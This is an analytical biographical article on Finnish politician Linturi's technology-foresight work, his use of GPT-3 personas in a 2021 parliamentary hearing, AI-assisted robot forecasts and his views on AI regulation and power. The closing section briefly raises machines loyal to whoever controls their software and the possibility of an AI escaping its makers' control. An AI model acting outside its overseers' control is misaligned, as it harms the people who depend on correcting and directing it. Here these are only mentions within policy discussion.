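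*RIBRI*, the project page of the German partner, Fraunhofer ISI, describes the new procedure. Language-analysis software went through about 500,000 news items and picked out topics that had not appeared before. Scientists from each field then judged how mature each innovation was, how likely it was to be in wide use in 20 years, and how strong Europe's position was. The list also included social ideas such as basic income and car-free cities. This procedure depended less than the Finnish one on one online group's interests and two people's opinions. The scientists also estimated probability directly, while the Finnish formula only approximates it through maturity.

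The two projects' results sometimes differed. Fraunhofer ISI names hyperspectral imaging as one of more than 40 technologies with low maturity that would have many applications by 2038. Linturi and Kuusi had put the hyperspectral camera at level 5 of 7. At level 3 its total would have been 309, far below the top ten. The two teams may have had different uses in mind, but the example shows how much a single maturity grade can affect a technology's ranking. Linturi and colleagues left a full comparison of the methods for later.

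### Who has used it

Vähämäki, who started the project and chaired its steering group, has made the largest claims for the method. In his preface to Linturi and Kuusi's *Societal transformation 2018–2037* (2018), he called the book "perhaps the most important book ever written about radical technologies" and said that the OECD had used the model in a 2016 report as one of the world's best national foresight methods.

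A study of Finland's photonics industry drew on the 2018 results several times. When the European Commission was collecting information on new genomic techniques, Finland's Board for Gene Technology asked the committee whether it had looked at gene technology since 2018. Linturi updated the relevant part of the report in 2020. Experts have cited the results in parliamentary hearings, and the committee regularly refers to them in its own statements. However, Höyssä and Vähämäki helped draft those statements, so the statements are not independent endorsements.

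The City of Helsinki used the 2018 report as a source for its long-term planning, and Linturi and colleagues cite the city-centre plan, *Helsingin keskustavisio* (Kurki-Issakainen, Harsia and colleagues, 2020), as an example. In October 2020 the city's urban environment committee proposed that the city board approve the plan as a basis for further work on land use and transport, according to the minutes, City of Helsinki's *Kaupunkiympäristölautakunnan esitys kaupunginhallitukselle, Helsingin keskustavisio* (2020). The plan's policies were to serve as guidance rather than as binding decisions.

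An effect on national law is harder to find. The 2018 report lists 100 legislative objectives and 200 professions of the future, but Parliament does not have to act on any of the objectives. In 2016 Linturi wrote that many little-known topics from the first report had made progress in government and even led to regulatory changes that opened new markets, but he gave no example. Even a matching change in the law would be weak evidence of the report's influence, because other countries were often changing the same rules. Linturi noted in the same report that governments around the world were adjusting their laws to quadcopters.

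## Artificial intelligence in his parliamentary work and public views

In April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, Linturi arranged for the Committee for the Future to question GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020, at a meeting. The committee was preparing a statement on the European Commission's foresight work. It had already warned, in a statement on foreign and security policy, that systems like GPT-3 could hold millions of conversations at once on social media.

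### The hearing of April 2021

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, one predicted word at a time. In his written statement to the committee, *Tekoälyn nykytila ja sovellukset, pääpaino tekstiä tuottavassa ja dialogisessa tekoälyssä*, Linturi (2021) explained how a small service called Project December used this to produce conversation. The user first described the situation and the characters. The service then sent GPT-3 this description, the user's first line and the beginning of the computer's line, left blank for GPT-3 to fill in. After every reply, the service sent the whole dialogue again.

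The hearing used two such descriptions. "Muskie" was a high-tech entrepreneur modelled on Elon Musk, aware of being an AI and convinced that technology would solve most problems. "Saara" was an environmental expert modelled on Greta Thunberg, but instructed to back her arguments with facts. Each description came with a sample answer, in which Muskie praised solar-powered urban farming and Saara called for binding targets on food waste.

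Linturi and the committee's adviser Höyssä first practised on both personas to learn how to phrase questions. They then asked the personas some questions that members had sent in, reworded to suit the model. Members had asked whether technology would limit global warming even if politicians did nothing, what Finland would gain from the UN's sustainable development programme, how to solve mental health problems and how AI would raise the birth rate. On mental health, Muskie's answer was that the problem could not be solved, while Saara's was a basic income and guaranteed housing. On births, Muskie's answers mentioned immigration and then repeated that there was no solution. Saara's contained no proposal, even after several attempts to get one.

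The members steered the conversation at the meeting, mostly towards poverty. GPT-3 introduced Muskie as the head of a Russian start-up and recommended more local production. As Saara, it listed causes of poverty from unemployment to not speaking Finnish, and recommended creating good jobs near people's homes. Finally, the members asked both personas about their weekend plans and whether these involved colours. Linturi judged both replies to be in character.

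The transcripts also contain obvious errors. In one practice session, Saara's answer included a promise of more than 500,000 jobs from energy renovation and the claim that this was nearly half of Finland's workforce, when it is less than a fifth. A question to Muskie about storing summer sunshine for the winter produced muddled praise of Elon Musk. Linturi concluded that people had to check everything the model produced. He still found it useful for breadth, because specialists often overlook what lies outside their field. He suggested that a committee discuss a subject with several personas before hearing the human experts, so that members notice what the experts leave out.

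Linturi drew a bolder conclusion about bias in his draft of 7 April, writing that the contrast between the two personas "shows" that the framing of a question affects GPT-3 much more than any bias in its training data does. The final statement, dated four days later, says only that the test was intended to show this. The change was justified. The experiment established that a short description can turn the same model into two very different debaters, but both drew on the same training data, so comparing them would not reveal any bias they shared.

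In its *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021), the Committee for the Future noted that it may have been the first parliamentary committee in the world to consult an AI in a hearing. It also proposed an EU programme to develop foresight methods that use AI. Linturi recommended exploiting the benefits already within reach and making sure that global AI systems worked in Finnish and Swedish. He also wrote that if GPT-3's successors were producing ten billion individual articles a day by the end of the decade, mass media would be dead, most participants on social media would be virtual, and officials would receive more well-argued complaints than anyone could read.

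### The speech at the 2022 summit

In October 2022 the committee hosted the first World Summit of Committees of the Future and asked Linturi to demonstrate how well AI could imitate a human speaker. In *Introduction and remarks on the AI demonstration*, Linturi (2022) told the delegates that he had used three inexpensive services. GPT-3 wrote a speech for Gaia, an "Earth Mother", from a brief outline and his description of how she spoke, the people who had inspired her and her audience. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, drew the illustrations from his descriptions of topic and style. Synthesia, a service that animates talking heads, delivered the text with a face and voice he had picked.

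Linturi deleted repetition from the speech but said he had not added or changed a word or altered the order. By that account, GPT-3 wrote all of the text, though the outline, the character and the cuts were his. He did not say how many versions he had generated before choosing one. The demonstration therefore showed what one practised person could make with cheap tools, which was enough to support his warning that people could no longer rely on what they saw.

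### AI in the Radical Technology Inquirer

The most laborious part of the Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI) had always been working out how each technology might affect each of the 20 value-producing networks. In 2024 the committee started a pilot, limited to humanoid robots, to see whether generative AI could help.

EPTA's *AI-assisted technology foresight* explains how a human analyst described current robots from web searches and revised the 2018 descriptions of the networks. The team then had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 systematically combine the two sets of texts to look for effects in every network. They judged a prompt by whether its results seemed credible to an analyst who knew the source texts. This test catches nonsense but may favour answers the analyst already expects. The team kept the prompts and replies so that others could follow the process.

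*Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues, 2025), which Linturi co-authored, reports that AI helped refine the network descriptions, find possible effects over several rounds and assess them. Experts decided which effects mattered. The team found that open questions produced the most probable and familiar answers. They got less obvious effects when they made the model connect robots with a particular aim of a particular network. For manufacturing, these included illegal production, electronic waste and social classes based on robot ownership. For remote activity, they included emotional attachment to robot avatars and a new insurance market.

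The team judged that carefully guided AI had found effects even more comprehensively than experts had in earlier rounds. A longer list can contain more mistakes as well as more insights, and nobody can check its accuracy yet because the team expects the effects to appear over 5 to 20 years. The report gave the Committee for the Future something to discuss with others. The committee's topic at the Youth Parliament in March 2026 was humanoid robots, according to its *Pöytäkirja TuVP 14/2026 vp* (2026).

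By then the team was applying AI to all 100 technologies. The project ended in May 2026 with *Societal transformations 2026*, by Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, number 2/2026 in the committee's series. (EPTA's overview of the method numbers it 2/2025, apparently by mistake.) The team used generative AI in most steps, including the search for new technologies, which in 2018 had depended on links from a Facebook group. They sorted the 100 technologies into 12 groups and looked ahead to 2045.

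The study has a 90-page summary for people and more than 2,000 pages of appendices designed mainly for AI systems to read. Each technology has an entry with sources, a maturity assessment and expected effects, in a standard layout that lets software find related passages. Linturi built a chatbot, a custom version of ChatGPT, that uses the appendices as its database. The committee also offers the data and instructions as a package so that anyone can build a similar tool with another model.

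The report warns that the quality of the chatbot's answers depends on the model, even when the data and instructions are identical. In spring 2026 a free account offered only a basic reasoning mode, which the report considers sufficient for exploring its contents but not for deeper analysis. Readers can trace any single judgement through the sources and scoring criteria in the appendices, but checking all of them would be a huge job for five authors, let alone for a member of Parliament. The chatbot's answers are also AI summaries of material that AI helped to produce, so a mistake in the appendices can pass into an answer unnoticed.

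In his September 2025 speech, Linturi responded to such worries in general terms. He said that accountants make mistakes too, which is why companies have double-entry bookkeeping and auditors. He argued that organisations should give AI a defined share of the work and build human checks around it, instead of leaving each employee to use it as they like. The comparison is sensible, but auditors can check the books against receipts and bank statements. People reviewing a forecast for 2045 can check whether its sources are real and its reasoning holds, but they can't compare its predictions with events until then.

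Linturi had spent the summer directing AI models to write an application of about 10,000 lines that produces long business analyses. In the same speech, he warned that once anyone can make a good investment memo in an hour, the memos will be worth nothing, and the valuable skill will be getting somebody to read them.

### Supportive AI

Linturi's main political idea about AI is *tukiäly*, or supportive AI, which helps people pursue their own aims according to their own values. He set it out in June 2021, when Parliament was considering the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act. *Tekoälyn kansalais-/tukiälynäkökulman huomiointi tekoälyn sääntelyssä* (Linturi, 2021) called the proposal a justified and good opening, but objected that it treated organisations as the users of AI and citizens as people to whom AI is applied. Rules written that way could, in protecting citizens, deny them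 tools that would give them abilities talented people already have.

Linturi also criticized the proposed ban on harmful subliminal manipulation. He had taught manipulation and lobbying, and pointed out that manipulation is common in sales, politics and dating. He asked whether an AI's enthusiasm for climbing would count as harmful manipulation if a climber asked it for motivation and then had an accident. He wanted a narrow definition, and an exemption for systems whose users know that the conversation may be manipulative or have set its character themselves.

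He also objected to labelling every synthetic video. He was already giving some talks through an artificial head that looked steadily into the camera while he read from paper. He compared such help to a prosthesis, which is a private matter. The comparison is persuasive for a corrected gaze or a tired face, but weaker for a fully synthetic speaker, because the audience has not chosen the tool and may want to know what it is watching. At the 2022 summit, Linturi asked for transparency about an AI's information and motives, but for the benefit of its user. By 2025 he thought even colleagues would need verified connections and digital identification to be sure who was speaking.

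He argued more generally that regulators should supervise how AI behaves, much as authorities supervise people. In his view, a system that learns by watching and listening stores traces of what it takes in across billions of parameters, and nobody can list what those parameters contain. He held that an AI could avoid taking in any restricted personal data only if it could not see or hear.

In his May 2022 proposals for the summit's agenda, Linturi asked whether society could offer supportive AI as a public service, like libraries and public broadcasting. Contributors would collect the world's literature, art and science as training material in a shared project similar to Wikipedia. Governments would pay for the computing, and each citizen would shape personal advisers for different subjects. He expected the cost to be small compared with other public spending on culture and education, but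 gave no figures. A year earlier he had cited news reports that the computing to train GPT-3 cost about $7 million. That figure made the idea look affordable, but leading models have since become far more expensive to train.

Linturi told the summit that it would be decided during the 2020s whether people use AI according to their own values or those of companies and governments. The proposal is his answer to that choice. Public funding alone would not settle the question, because a government that pays for a model can also influence it. Linturi relies on users to set the values through their instructions, as he had done with Muskie and Saara. But whoever selects the training material and decides what the model may refuse has already made many choices before users give any instructions.

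The Committee for the Future published his proposals with those of other experts. Its own five questions, in *Tärkeimmät tulevaisuuskysymykset tulevaisuusvaliokuntien maailmankokoukselle* (2022), did not include a public AI service. The committee did share his concern about control, and one of its questions was how people could get reliable information when companies and states run the algorithms that distribute it.

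### How many robots, and how soon

Linturi's most testable forecast is about humanoid robots. In September 2025 he expected the world to have between 100,000 and a few million of them in 2030, about a billion in the early 2040s, and more humanoids than people by 2050. To show that this was more than a vision, he said that China had made humanoids a national priority and that many American companies were already running pilots. Unlike older robots, he said, one controlled by generative AI could watch a video of a task and copy it, or ask an online service to generate a video of itself doing the job and copy that.

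This would require the number of robots to grow by about 87 per cent a year for eleven years, from one million in 2030 to a billion in 2041. Growth could then fall below 30 per cent a year, but passing the human population by 2050 would still mean adding nearly a billion robots a year, roughly ten times the world's current output of motor vehicles. Factories already make more than a billion phones a year, but robots also need legs, motors and large batteries.

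Other forecasters are at least as optimistic. The World Economic Forum's *Humanoid robots offer both disruption and promise. Here's why* (2025) cites estimates of billions by 2040. RethinkX's *insights into humanoid robotics*, from a think tank that studies technological disruption, predicts more than a billion within two decades and urges countries to mobilise for it. This agreement adds little support, because they all extrapolate from a very small base. The UK government's *Summary Report Humanoids* instead reports high uncertainty about how the robots will improve, how soon, and whether they will be worth their cost. That assessment used information up to December 2024, according to the UK government's *Rapid Technology Assessment*, so it predates some of the progress Linturi had in mind. Its question about cost is still the right one, because making the robots a national priority can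 fund factories without making households want the product.

The report Linturi co-wrote is also more cautious than his speech. Björkroth and colleagues point out that the internet was technically mature long before most of the world used it, and that regulation or people's unease with almost-human machines could slow the spread of robots.

### The bricklayer and the painter

Linturi expects AI and robots to do nearly all of today's jobs better than people before children born now have finished school. In a speech, he used an example to explain what this might do to the economy. A bricklayer and a painter are each building a house. The bricklayer could build both fireplaces and the painter could paint both sets of walls. But one hour of the painter's work costs the bricklayer three or four hours of take-home pay, so he should paint his own walls even if it takes him three times as long.

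Suppose an hour of the painter's time costs the bricklayer three and a half hours' pay. He must then lay bricks for 35 hours to pay for a job that takes the painter 10, but he could paint the walls himself in 30 and save five hours. At four hours' pay he would save ten, and at three he would save nothing. In general, doing the job himself saves time whenever he needs fewer hours to do an hour of the painter's work than to earn the money for it.

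Taxes explain much of the gap, though Linturi did not name them as the cause. The customer's price includes value-added tax, social contributions, overheads and profit, and the bricklayer pays it from income that has already been taxed. If the bricklayer and the painter earn the same, a ratio of three and a half means a worker keeps about 29 per cent of what the customer pays. The example also assumes that the bricklayer paints well enough and could otherwise spend those hours on paid work. If he has no extra work to take, he gains even more by painting his own walls.

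AI matters to Linturi's argument because it makes amateurs faster. A bricklayer who paints six times slower than a painter should hire one, but if AI halves his time, he should do the painting himself. Linturi connected this to Adam Smith's account of specialisation and to the economist Herbert Simon's emphasis on the limits of human reasoning. He argued that people specialise because nobody can learn everything, whereas AI does not have that limit, and what one system learns, all can learn. He concluded that people would do more for themselves, so trade, the measured economy and tax revenue would all shrink.

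The mechanism is real, but it doesn't so easily lead to Linturi's conclusion. Machines would help the painter as well. A robot's work carries no income tax or social contributions, so much of the gap in the example would disappear from a painting firm's price. The firm could also use its robot every day, while the bricklayer's would stand idle once his walls were painted. Hiring the firm might then become cheaper than doing the job oneself. The same speech also supports this view. Linturi predicted that manufacturers would keep ownership of their products and sell their use, as Tesla had begun to do with rides, and that service companies would supply many robots with skills and instructions. Governments can tax that trade. His argument is stronger on tax revenue from wages, which would still be at risk.

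*Elämän tarkoitus ja tekoäly* ("The Meaning of Life and Artificial Intelligence"), a short book Linturi wrote with Kari Angeria, is about what people would do in such an economy. Linturi said they wrote it slowly, to work out for themselves what role people and society would have once machines did the work better. Each chapter opens with a story, and the characters include the hero-king Gilgamesh, a samurai, a prisoner in a concentration camp and a present-day single mother. In the speech, his short answer to the question of what people would do was that they still play chess, although computers play it better.

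### Power over the machines

Linturi thinks the biggest challenge is probably how people divide power, because the division of wealth follows from it. Dictators have always needed subjects to run the factories, the administration and the army, and those subjects could strike, desert or refuse to shoot. He argued that a dictator with robots would no longer need them. He had raised the same worry in 2022, when he asked how democracies would survive once AI and machine armies were helping totalitarian governments. In 2025 he told his listeners that they didn't have to believe in this outcome, at least not within 25 years.

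The argument is strong on the army and the police, where refusal has mattered most, but less complete on the economy. A robot state would still need chips, spare parts, energy and software, and few countries could produce all of these alone. The dictator would depend on far fewer people, some of them abroad, but those few could have great influence.

Linturi's remark about household robots shows where such influence might lie. Hundreds of millions of machines with eyes, ears and a network connection would see much more of daily life than Tesla's cameras do now, and they could also act. He advised people to consider whom the robots would be loyal to after the next update. Even an owner who has paid for a robot and given it orders for years cannot control this if the manufacturer can replace its software overnight. The speech ends with a hopeful picture in which crime has ended because robots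 refuse orders that would harm people or nature. This also depends on who controls the software, because somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and that person could be the dictator.

In all these cases the danger comes from the people who control the machines. The existential threat Linturi wrote about in 2022 was that technology lets ever smaller groups cause ever greater destruction. His parliamentary statements of 2021 and 2022 and his 2025 speech do not discuss an AI system that escapes everyone's control, including its makers'. He touches on related questions, but neither predicts that this will happen nor rules it out. In 2021 he wrote that AI obviously lacked will and feelings, yet he found it interesting to ask what different systems were aiming at. In 2025 he said that AI was now developing itself, still with human help, by preparing training material and teaching the next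 generation of models. He called the singularity a turning point beyond which nobody can foresee how the world will be organised.
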